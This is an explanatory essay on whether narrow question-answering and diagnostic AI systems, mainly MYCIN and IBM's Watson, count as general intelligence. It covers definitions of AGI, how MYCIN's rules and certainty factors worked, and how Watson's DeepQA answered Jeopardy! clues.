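# Whether narrow question-answering and diagnostic AI systems count as general intelligence

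## The question and its terms

Some computer programs answer quiz questions or diagnose disease as well as human experts do. There is a long-running dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) over whether these programs are generally intelligent or only good at those tasks. The dispute starts from a difference in how people judge each other and how they judge machines. When someone wins quiz championships or recognises a rare infection from a handful of symptoms, people usually expect her to be able to follow a complicated argument and learn a new job quickly too. They usually don't expect such broader abilities from a machine with the same record.

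MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections using rules taken from physicians. Watson, an IBM system, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Current general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can answer quiz questions, suggest diagnoses and do many other tasks, although nobody built them specifically for either quizzes or diagnosis.

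The unequal treatment of people and machines may reflect prejudice or good reasons. To find out which, it helps to separate two questions that people conflate in ordinary conversation. These are the definitional question of what general intelligence is and the evidential question of what success at one task shows about a system's other abilities.

People can agree on what general intelligence means but disagree about what abilities a system has, or the reverse. Suppose two observers both define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. One may think that no system could answer such varied quiz questions without wide abilities, while the other thinks that fast search through a large store of text would be enough. Two engineers who know exactly what Watson can and cannot do may still argue over whether its abilities count as intelligence.

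Psychologists have long gauged human intelligence with the "g-factor", a statistical measure of what a person's results on different mental tests have in common. But many psychologists doubt whether any IQ test measures intelligence in a general way, as Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) note in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) grant at most that IQ-style puzzle solving correlates with some wider set of capacities in humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not accept this as proof of human-level general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted by TRT World, likewise argues that a machine that matches a person's test score may not be able to do what that person can do outside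 the test. These objections mean that human data cannot support the inference from a machine's test score to wider ability, but the score could still be good evidence if someone found other support for that inference.

### How chess changed its standing

The history of chess programs shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess as a starting point partly because people generally held that skilful play requires thinking. He hoped that a solution would help with harder problems, among them translation and logical deduction. He also argued that success would force people either to admit that a machine might think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

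Shannon's method explains why the second response became so tempting. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined one complete line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore had the machine look only a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The machine rates each move by the lowest score the opponent can force in reply, then plays the move with the highest rating. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, which score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so the machine plays the first. Neither the formula nor the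 search refers to anything outside chess.

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, worked on the same broad principle with far more computing power. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. *ComputerChess History*, written after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue's predecessor but before he lost to Deep Blue, had predicted that computers would overtake humans in "a domain thought to be uniquely human". After Deep Blue won, views of chess changed. Critics put the victory down to brute force, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel now give Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI, since it could not apply its ability to any unrelated problem. They also repeat a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

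One explanation of why skill at chess no longer counts as a sign of intelligence is that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, because they want to keep a special place for human beings. Another is that people learned something about chess. When every strong player was human, everyone who played well also had language, common sense and the rest of a human mind, so it was natural to suppose that playing well depended on them. Chess programs showed that it doesn't. On this account, the definition of intelligence can stay the same, but skill at chess is now weaker evidence of it.

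Both explanations predict that chess would lose its prestige, so the loss does not decide between them. A better indication is whether a critic can say beforehand which ability a task is supposed to require, and how else that ability would show itself. Such a claim can be tested on a machine. A critic who discounts the task only after a machine has mastered it, and can give no reason except the machine's success, can be accused of moving the goalposts. The same check applies to quiz questions and diagnosis.

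### Narrow AI

A narrow AI system performs well only on a fixed, limited range of tasks. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks, not how well the system performs them. A pocket calculator is narrow even though no human can match it at arithmetic. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), described narrow AI as AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence to perform", at human level or better. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term from Kurzweil.

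Pennachin and Goertzel list medical diagnosis, along with chess and theorem proving, among the specialised areas in which narrow programs operate. Their list describes the programs of their day. It does not imply that every system that diagnoses is narrow, since physicians also diagnose and have general intelligence.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds a practical sign that a system is narrow. If the context or the required behaviour changes a little, people typically need to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system to restore its performance. An observer can check for this without defining intelligence, although people may disagree about what counts as "a little".

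### General intelligence and AGI

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Pennachin and Goertzel describe it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge, and to reason, in a variety of domains. They expect a generally intelligent system to learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and to get better at new types of problem with experience. In earlier work they defined it as the ability to achieve "complex goals in complex environments", and they concede that judging what is complex is partly subjective. In a later introduction to the field, Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition as part of what the field studies.

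Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence. The term was in use by 1997, though press accounts, including TRT World's, often date it to the 2007 book that opens with Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Gubrud's 1997 definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI as a program that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself autonomously. Unlike most other definitions, theirs also includes the program having its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

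Gubrud's definition uses the human brain as its standard, as do many others. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) requires a model to solve the full range of problems that humans can, though not necessarily by human methods. TRT World quotes OpenAI's definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"General" describes how wide a range of things a system can do, while "human-level" describes how well it does them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. *Essentials of general intelligence* extends the idea of generality to animals, on a scale that starts with fixed, inborn responses and continues through the flexible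 learning of higher animals. An ape can therefore have a fair degree of general intelligence and still fall far short of human level on most tasks that people care about.

Humans may not be a good standard of generality. Pennachin and Goertzel consider human intelligence "not all that general" because much of it is specialised for vision, movement and social life, and because people estimate probabilities far better when a problem is framed as a familiar social situation than when it is abstract. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, goes further and argues that humans are not general intelligences, so AGI and human-level AI cannot be the same thing.

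The word "general" has several meanings. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, rejects the idea that an AGI must solve every problem, a goal that no researcher in the field has proposed. Many people take "general" to mean able to solve every problem that humans can solve. In mathematical work it can mean able to solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. Wang also describes a more modest reading, in which a general system can at least attempt any problem that someone can represent to it. In a 2007 paper, he and Goertzel had asked for the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". An observer can assess a quiz or diagnostic program by what it does today if generality means present performance across human tasks, but has to ask what the program could learn if generality means potential.

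Some writers doubt that a simple division between narrow and general intelligence is useful. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) places several grades of general-purpose AI between narrow systems and full AGI, ranging from systems that adapt to tasks outside their training to systems that perform most tasks at expert level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the division. They think every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others, and that no neutral method can combine its strengths and weaknesses into a single number. If they are right, the question of whether a diagnostic program counts as general intelligence has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which goals and environments matter.

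Definitions also matter in practice. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model Astra might be AGI, Musser observed that AI had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions but still lacked essential faculties by others.

### Tasks, environments and benchmarks

A task is a kind of problem with a goal and some way of telling success from failure. How many tasks a system can do depends on how finely one divides them. Diagnosis is one task if tasks are divided by profession but thousands if they are divided by disease, so the same program can look narrow or broad.

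The environment is the setting in which a system acts and receives its score. Shannon chose chess partly because its permitted moves and final goal are sharply defined. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that this orderliness makes chess a weaker sign of intelligence. They cite a definition of intelligence as the ability "to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions", and chess, with its few kinds of piece and fixed rules, is very predictable compared with the human world. They add that predictability is relative, since a creature that lived inside stars might find the human world as orderly as we find chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people also fail in most possible environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space, and that nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

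A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Its tasks take place in a simplified environment. A medical examination question, for example, may describe a patient in one paragraph and offer five possible answers, while a physician in a clinic must first gather that information by deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that tests for the arrival of human-level AGI may be fairly easy to state, such as a robot that graduates from university, but that measures of partial progress remain controversial. People who present success at quizzes or diagnosis as a step towards general intelligence are claiming partial progress.

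### What the dispute turns on

A question-answering or diagnostic system may reach a correct answer by looking it up, following a rule or working out what would cause the symptoms, and critics often give credit for only some of these methods. Pennachin and Goertzel hold that intelligence is "about what, not how", though they allow that any sufficiently intelligent system may need certain inner processes.

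A score records how a system did on particular questions under particular conditions. People disagree about what else they can infer from it, because a machine can have one ability without the others that accompany it in people.

*Generality* is the range of tasks, goals and environments in which a system succeeds. Researchers have proposed formal measures of it, but they disagree on which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

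*Transfer* is a system's use of what it learned in one domain to perform better, or learn faster, in another. Extending a program from diagnosing infections to diagnosing heart disease is more clearly transfer if the program adapts itself than if its engineers adapt it by hand.

*Goal structure* covers which goals a system pursues, who sets them, how they divide into subgoals and whether the system can revise them. The builders of a quiz program set its goal, and people disagree over whether intelligence requires more than skill in reaching a goal set by someone else.

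## How MYCIN diagnosed infections and what it could not represent

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from specialists to cases in one domain. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician typed in facts about a patient, and the program replied with the likely bacteria and a choice of antibiotics. Because people wrote all of its rules, anyone can trace how it reached an answer. Newell, one of the founders of AI research, called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems" in the foreword to *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), which collected the results of nearly ten years of work on the program.

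### A consultation

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man. MYCIN prompts the physician for the patient's name, sex and age, and then for any organisms the laboratory has grown from his samples. The physician reports an unidentified organism from a blood culture. It is rod-shaped and "gram-negative", which means that it does not hold a standard dye. When prompted for how the organism probably entered the body, the physician answers that it came through the gut and rates his certainty at 6 out of 10. Other questions cover burns, weakened immunity and fever.

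After about fifty questions, MYCIN reports a blood infection and lists four possible causes: *E. coli*, *Klebsiella*, *Enterobacter* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. It recommends gentamicin, which covers all four, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days. It calculates the dose from the patient's weight and adds a warning to change the dose if his kidneys fail.

MYCIN's medical knowledge is stored as rules, about 200 in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. Each rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. For example, if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN checks a rule's conditions against the facts it has stored about the patient. If all the conditions hold, it stores the conclusion too, and other rules can then use it.

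MYCIN selects rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a conclusion and working back to the facts that would support it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes how every consultation starts with the same rule: if the patient has an organism that requires treatment, list the possible drugs and choose the best. MYCIN has no facts yet, so it looks for rules that could establish whether an organism requires treatment. One applies to organisms associated with significant disease, so MYCIN must next establish whether the organism is significant. Another rule concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule can infer where a sample came from, so MYCIN prompts the physician for the answer. The consultation continues in this way, forming a tree of goals and subgoals.

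This method keeps the questions relevant because MYCIN drops a rule as soon as one condition fails, without asking about the remaining conditions. It asks the physician for laboratory results first and uses its rules to infer them only if the physician does not have them. For matters that need judgement, such as whether an organism is only a contaminant, it tries its rules before asking.

The physician can type WHY in reply to any question. MYCIN then displays the rule it is trying to apply, and each further WHY brings up the rule one step higher in the chain. The display accurately records the program's steps and can look like a grasp of the reasons for a diagnosis, but it offers no explanation beyond the rules themselves. MYCIN uses all its rules in the same way, and the book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, acknowledges that they generally do not distinguish a causal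 link (streptomycin can cause deafness) from a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) or a chance association.

After listing the likely organisms, MYCIN looks up the drugs for each one and how often each drug had worked against that organism in Stanford's laboratory tests. It gives priority to drugs with high success rates, checks whether the patient has any reason to avoid them, and, where possible, chooses one drug that covers several organisms. The list of candidate drugs depends only on which organisms MYCIN has identified, which matters in the cholera example below.

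### Certainty factors

The physicians who supplied the rules rarely spoke in certainties. According to the chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they used expressions such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". MYCIN's builders therefore attached a *certainty factor* to each rule and each stored fact, a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means certainly true, −1 means certainly false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out.

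MYCIN combines these numbers in three steps. Shortliffe gives the example of a rule that if an organism is gram-positive and round and grows in chains, then it is *Streptococcus*, with a strength of 0.7. Suppose the three conditions have certainty factors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

1. MYCIN gives the conditions as a group the value of the weakest, which is 0.8.
2. It multiplies this by the strength of the rule: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If no other rule has contributed, this is the certainty factor for *Streptococcus*.
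3. Suppose that a second rule also supports *Streptococcus* and contributes 0.4. MYCIN adds 0.4 of the distance that remains between 0.56 and 1, which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

If two rules contribute positive values X and Y, the result is X + Y(1 − X). The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. When both values are negative, the same formula is applied to their absolute values and the result is made negative.

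MYCIN's certainty factors are not probabilities. In one of van Melle's sample sessions, MYCIN gives a single organism a certainty factor of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*. The organism cannot be both, so the two probabilities could add up to at most 1, but these figures add up to 1.44.

The method had weaknesses that its builders knew about. Many weak rules together could push the total close to certainty. Five rules that contribute 0.4 each, for example, give 0.92. In the early version, a single piece of contrary evidence could also outweigh any number of supporting rules. If eight or nine rules had brought a hypothesis to 0.999, one opposing rule of strength 0.8 cut it to 0.199. MYCIN counted a condition as true only if its certainty factor was above 0.2, so the hypothesis no longer counted as true. In about 1977 the builders changed the formula for conflicting evidence, which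 raised the result in the same case to about 0.99. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later argued that belief networks, which represent uncertain links with ordinary probability theory, overcome many of the method's limitations.

MYCIN's builders kept certainty factors because the program gave good advice despite the method's flaws. Those flaws mattered less because MYCIN could recommend treatment for several leading diagnoses at once. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that the method would have been open to doubt if MYCIN had needed to pick the single best diagnosis.

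### The blinded evaluation

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's drug choices with physicians' choices. An earlier test on blood infections had gone well, but the judges had known which advice came from the program. An edited version of the article, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describes how the new study avoided this problem.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each read a summary of every case and prescribed treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions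 then judged the ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" (80 per prescriber) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
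| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 2 in total |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, while the best of the faculty specialists received 50. The study found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together. The results support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that MYCIN's choices compared favourably with those of specialists, but they do not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists.

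The judges often disagreed with one another, which helps explain why the winning rating was only 65%. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four judges had chosen penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN also prescribed fewer drugs than the physicians who had treated the patients. They had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

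Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and mention that MYCIN had also done well on several hundred others. For the question of general intelligence, the use of written summaries matters more, because someone else had already gathered the information, as in a medical examination question. The comparison was fair, since the physicians worked from the same summaries, but it left out much of the work in which a physician draws on wider abilities.

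Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical setting. MYCIN's builders had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

### McCarthy's critique

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, accepted that MYCIN matched experts in bacterial diseases when people used it as intended. He criticized its *ontology*, the set of things a program can have information about. MYCIN's ontology contains bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

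A MYCIN consultation includes many questions about a patient, but the program cannot compare two patients' infections. According to Shortliffe's description of the design, MYCIN can create records for several cultures, organisms or drugs in a single consultation, but for only one person. McCarthy concluded that it would be hard to modify MYCIN to learn from its experience, since learning would involve comparing the present case with earlier ones.

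MYCIN also had trouble with new diseases. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the bacterium that causes it only after the Stanford team had finished MYCIN. The program worked from a fixed list of 120 organisms, and a person had to add any new one. McCarthy reported that if a physician entered a bacterium that MYCIN did not have on file, it replied "unrecognized response". It checked an unfamiliar answer against its synonyms and looked for spelling mistakes, and if neither check found a match, it showed sample answers and asked again.

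McCarthy's best-known example is cholera. If a physician tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, so he needs immediate treatment for the diarrhoea. MYCIN makes this mistake because it selects drugs that work against the organism without predicting what will happen to the patient in the meantime.

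Under the lecture heading *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy traced this to a more general gap. MYCIN did not predict the effects of its own advice. It could not estimate when a patient was likely to go home, or what might go wrong if the physician gave him penicillin. Cholera was harder still, because the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the patient is losing fluid. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem to find a convenient way to express what people know about such simultaneous events. He added that a more advanced MYCIN might need to take into account that a patient will refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him he needs it.

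McCarthy also doubted that rules of MYCIN's kind could represent common-sense knowledge at all. His example was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain the absence of one. A rule captures the fact only as part of one procedure. If he was right, adding more rules would not be enough to give MYCIN common sense.

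Some of the missing knowledge was arguably in the program indirectly, because the physicians who supplied the rules had considered what the treatments would do to patients. They also allowed for danger when they set the strengths of the rules, giving extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. MYCIN therefore gave more weight to a deadly organism without any representation of death. This worked as long as the physicians had foreseen the situation, but MYCIN had no access to their reasons and could not apply them to a case they had not foreseen.

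McCarthy had argued since 1958, long before MYCIN existed, that programs need common sense, so he can hardly be accused of changing his standard to exclude it. He also gave specific questions that a program with common sense should be able to answer, which anyone could put to a later system. His standard is not fully exact, however. Under the heading *What Is Common Sense?*, he admits that researchers had not reached a consensus on the subject.

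### Brittleness

McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Such a system may perform very well inside its intended range but fail just outside it.

MYCIN cannot continue when it is given a bacterium it does not recognize, so the physician can see that something is wrong. If the organism is cholera, however, MYCIN accepts it and gives advice in the usual form, and nothing warns the physician that the case lies outside the program's competence. This second kind of failure is more dangerous because the physician has no sign of it, and a test made up only of meningitis cases cannot reveal it.

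A programmer could have prevented the cholera mistake in McCarthy's example by adding a rule, or a warning to look elsewhere for treatment. But somebody would first have to notice the problem, and the fix would not cover other diseases in which the patient urgently needs care for something other than the infection. Such fixes reduce the number of failures without enabling the program to detect new ones.

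The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about how much this mattered in practice. Some thought that doctors could use MYCIN if someone kept it up to date with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others thought that it was far from ready because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and find out elsewhere how to treat it.

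### Domain knowledge and common sense

Supporters of expert systems answered complaints about their lack of common sense by arguing that expertise consists mostly of knowledge about the domain. People associate this argument most with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who contributed to Buchanan and Shortliffe's book. On this view, a specialist outperforms a medical student because she knows far more about infections, and a program with the same knowledge can perform as well as she does using quite simple methods of reasoning.

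MYCIN is good evidence for this view. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success first to its detailed knowledge of meningitis, which was more comprehensive than that of most physicians. They added that a rare disease stayed in the program once someone had entered it, and that the program's knowledge included recommendations too recent for any textbook. By contrast, its reasoning method, backward chaining, was simple and well known, and MYCIN's builders were somewhat surprised that it was adequate for expert-level reasoning. They later removed the medical rules and used the remaining program, called EMYCIN, to build systems for other subjects.

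McCarthy accepted part of this, writing that MYCIN "does reasonably well without common sense", provided that the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations. In the discussion after the lecture, printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense. He thought it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own, and gave chess programs as another example of useful systems that have none.

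Feigenbaum and McCarthy therefore disagree less about MYCIN than it may seem. Feigenbaum explains how a program can choose antibiotics as well as a specialist, McCarthy describes what such a program still cannot do, and both can be correct. If specialised knowledge and simple reasoning are enough for expert performance, then expert performance, like skill at chess, is weak evidence of general intelligence. Feigenbaum's defence of MYCIN's usefulness thus makes it harder to infer any broader ability from its success. Buchanan and Shortliffe, who helped build MYCIN, claimed only that programs like it "embody some intelligence".

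MYCIN gives little support to the idea that general intelligence is a large collection of specialised knowledge, so that a program with enough rules about enough subjects would have it. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes MYCIN's method as suited to problems where the possible answers come from a fixed list, the data need interpreting only once, and a limited vocabulary is enough to describe the problem. Choosing drugs for meningitis from a written summary meets these conditions quite well, but looking after a patient whose condition changes from hour to hour does not, and neither do most tasks in ordinary life.

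McCarthy's evidence that MYCIN was narrow is strong because it comes from the program's design rather than from a test score. MYCIN could not represent illness or death, predict the effects of its own advice or compare two patients, so it falls far short of any definition of general intelligence that requires success in many environments. His critique applies to a program whose builders had to write down in advance everything it could take into account. Diagnostic systems that acquire their knowledge in other ways may not have the same gaps and need to be examined separately.

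## How Watson answered quiz questions and whether it understood them

Watson drew its answers from encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works written for human readers, whereas MYCIN could use only the medical knowledge that people had put into rules for it. IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, in which three contestants see a clue and compete to press a buzzer first. A wrong answer costs money, so a good player needs to know when to stay silent. By the show's convention, contestants phrase their answers as questions, such as "What is Chicago?"

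*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains why the IBM team did not write rules or build special databases for each subject. A sample of 20,000 past clues used 2,500 different words for the kind of thing being asked for, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Watson could simply look up the answer in an existing database for fewer than 2% of clues. The team instead built DeepQA, software that collects many possible answers, mostly from ordinary text, and weighs the evidence for each.

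### One clue through DeepQA

Ferrucci (2010), in slides also called *Building Watson*, uses a $600 clue about cell division as an example. According to the clue, mitosis splits the nucleus and cytokinesis splits "this liquid cushioning the nucleus". Contestants have to name the liquid, which is cytoplasm.

DeepQA starts by parsing the clue's grammar and looking for the phrase that the answer would replace, here "this liquid". It also picks out the word that gives the type of answer, here "liquid", without trying at this stage to work out what the word means. Some clues need to be split up. To answer a clue about which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States lies farthest north, DeepQA has to find the four countries first (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea at the time) and then compare their positions.

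DeepQA next turns the clue into several queries and runs them on its stored texts and databases. The search is broad because no later step can recover an answer it misses. DeepQA then extracts several hundred candidate answers from the titles and passages it finds. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was among the top 250. The candidates for the cell-division clue included organelle, vacuole, cytoplasm, plasma, mitochondria and blood. Quick tests then cut the list to roughly 100.

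DeepQA searches again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. More than 50 components then score the evidence, and some of them check whether the candidate is the right type of thing. When they checked whether each candidate was a liquid, plasma scored 0.7, cytoplasm and vacuole 0.2, and organelle 0.1. Plasma would have won on that evidence alone. But one passage described cytoplasm as a fluid surrounding the nucleus, which supports cytoplasm if a fluid is a liquid. WordNet, a database of English words, did not settle the point. DeepQA also had a list of relations that software had extracted from large amounts of text, and fluids counted as liquids in that list. This raised cytoplasm's score.

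Other components compare the wording of the clue with the wording of a passage. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which DeepQA found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A component that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score. Another compares grammatical structure and scores Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who was pardoned and Nixon is the object of "pardoned". Other components handle dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and DeepQA eliminated Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

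DeepQA then merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines all the scores into one confidence for each candidate. The team ran the system on clues with known answers, and a statistical model learned how much weight to give each score for each kind of clue. The weights matter when the evidence conflicts. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, simple search favoured Bolivia, because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news. Geographical evidence and the wording of other passages favoured Argentina, the correct answer, which Watson ranked higher. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), Boris Katz, a language researcher at MIT, described this weighing of candidates as the most important part of the design.

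Finally, Watson presses the buzzer if its confidence is high enough, given the state of the game. With a higher threshold, it answers fewer clues but gets a larger share of them right. In tests before the match, when Watson attempted the 70% of clues on which it was most confident, it got about 85% of them right. Ken Jennings, who once won 74 games in a row, answered 62% of clues in those games and got 92% of his answers right. The comparison slightly favors Watson, because Jennings could answer only when he beat two opponents to the buzzer, and Watson didn't have to do that in the tests.

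Watson's confidence scores served the same purpose as MYCIN's certainty factors, but they came from a record of past successes and failures, whereas physicians had estimated the strengths of MYCIN's rules. Watson's developers could therefore check the scores against new clues. If the scores were accurate, about 80% of answers with 80% confidence should be correct.

### The match

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, another champion, over three days in February 2011. *Weighing Watson's Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Watson ran on 90 IBM Power 750 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory, and had no connection to the internet. A single core would have needed about two hours for one clue, but all of them together took two to six seconds.

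The contest did not test everything human players can do. Watson could not see or hear, so IBM sent it each clue as a text file at the moment the other players saw it. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, and categories that the host has to explain aloud. Watson was also extremely quick on the buzzer when its confidence was high, which had nothing to do with how well it handled language.

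Ferrucci and colleagues warned before the match that a few games would be weak statistical evidence of how well Watson answered questions. Their tests on more than 2,000 clues are better evidence. Watson was a large improvement on IBM's earlier question-answering system, which had answered only 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly after four weeks of adaptation.

Lillian Lee, who studies language processing at Cornell University, told Communications of the ACM that the criticism that Deep Blue relied on brute force does not apply to Watson, because Watson had to work out how to weigh and combine very different kinds of evidence. She called Watson an extraordinary achievement. Ferrucci was more cautious about language, saying his team had "only scratched the surface".

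### "What is leg?" and "Toronto"

For one clue in the category "Olympic Oddities", contestants had to name the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. According to *Watson's Mistakes* (2015), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, Jennings guessed that Eyser had only one hand. Watson then answered "What is leg?" and the host accepted it, but the judges stopped the game and ruled the answer wrong. Eyser's oddity was that he was missing a leg.

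DeepQA's design suggests how this could happen. Its candidates are short pieces of retrieved text, and any article about Eyser would mention his leg, which is anatomical, but would not necessarily call the missing leg an oddity. According to Darwinian Conservatism, Wikipedia's article on Eyser did not contain that word. A human reader would not need it, since everyone knows that gymnasts normally have two legs. If a human contestant had said "leg" just after Jennings's guess, listeners might have taken it as short for "he was missing a leg". Watson's answer can't be read that way, because Watson could not hear what Jennings had said.

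Watson's best-known mistake came in the final clue of a game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human players answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks showing its low confidence, which was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Watson probably would not have answered in an ordinary round, but every player has to answer the final clue. It had bet only $947, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM's Watson on 'Jeopardy'* (2011).

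CIO Insight's *IBM’s Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reports Ferrucci's explanation that Watson gave category names little weight because in *Jeopardy!* they only weakly suggest the type of answer. If the clue had contained the words "U.S. city", American cities would have scored higher. Several U.S. towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team, which probably added to the confusion. The New Atlantis (2011) points out that no word in the clue or category is strongly associated with Chicago. A search for the clue's wording therefore had little chance of finding the answer.

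A person who reads the category "U.S. Cities" assumes the answer must be a U.S. city, but DeepQA treated the category as one more piece of evidence, which other evidence could outweigh. This was sensible in general, because many categories are puns or jokes ("tutu much" was about ballet), but it went wrong when the category was literal.

Neither error proves by itself that Watson lacked understanding, because people make mistakes too. Jennings was also wrong about Eyser, and all three players missed a clue about a museum in Paris. But when people answer wrongly, they usually still give the kind of thing the clue asks for. The museum clue asked for a period of art, and Jennings and Rutter named cubism and impressionism. Watson named Picasso, although the correct answer, "modern art", was third on its list. Katz concluded from blunders like these that Watson was incapable of anything like human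 cognition.

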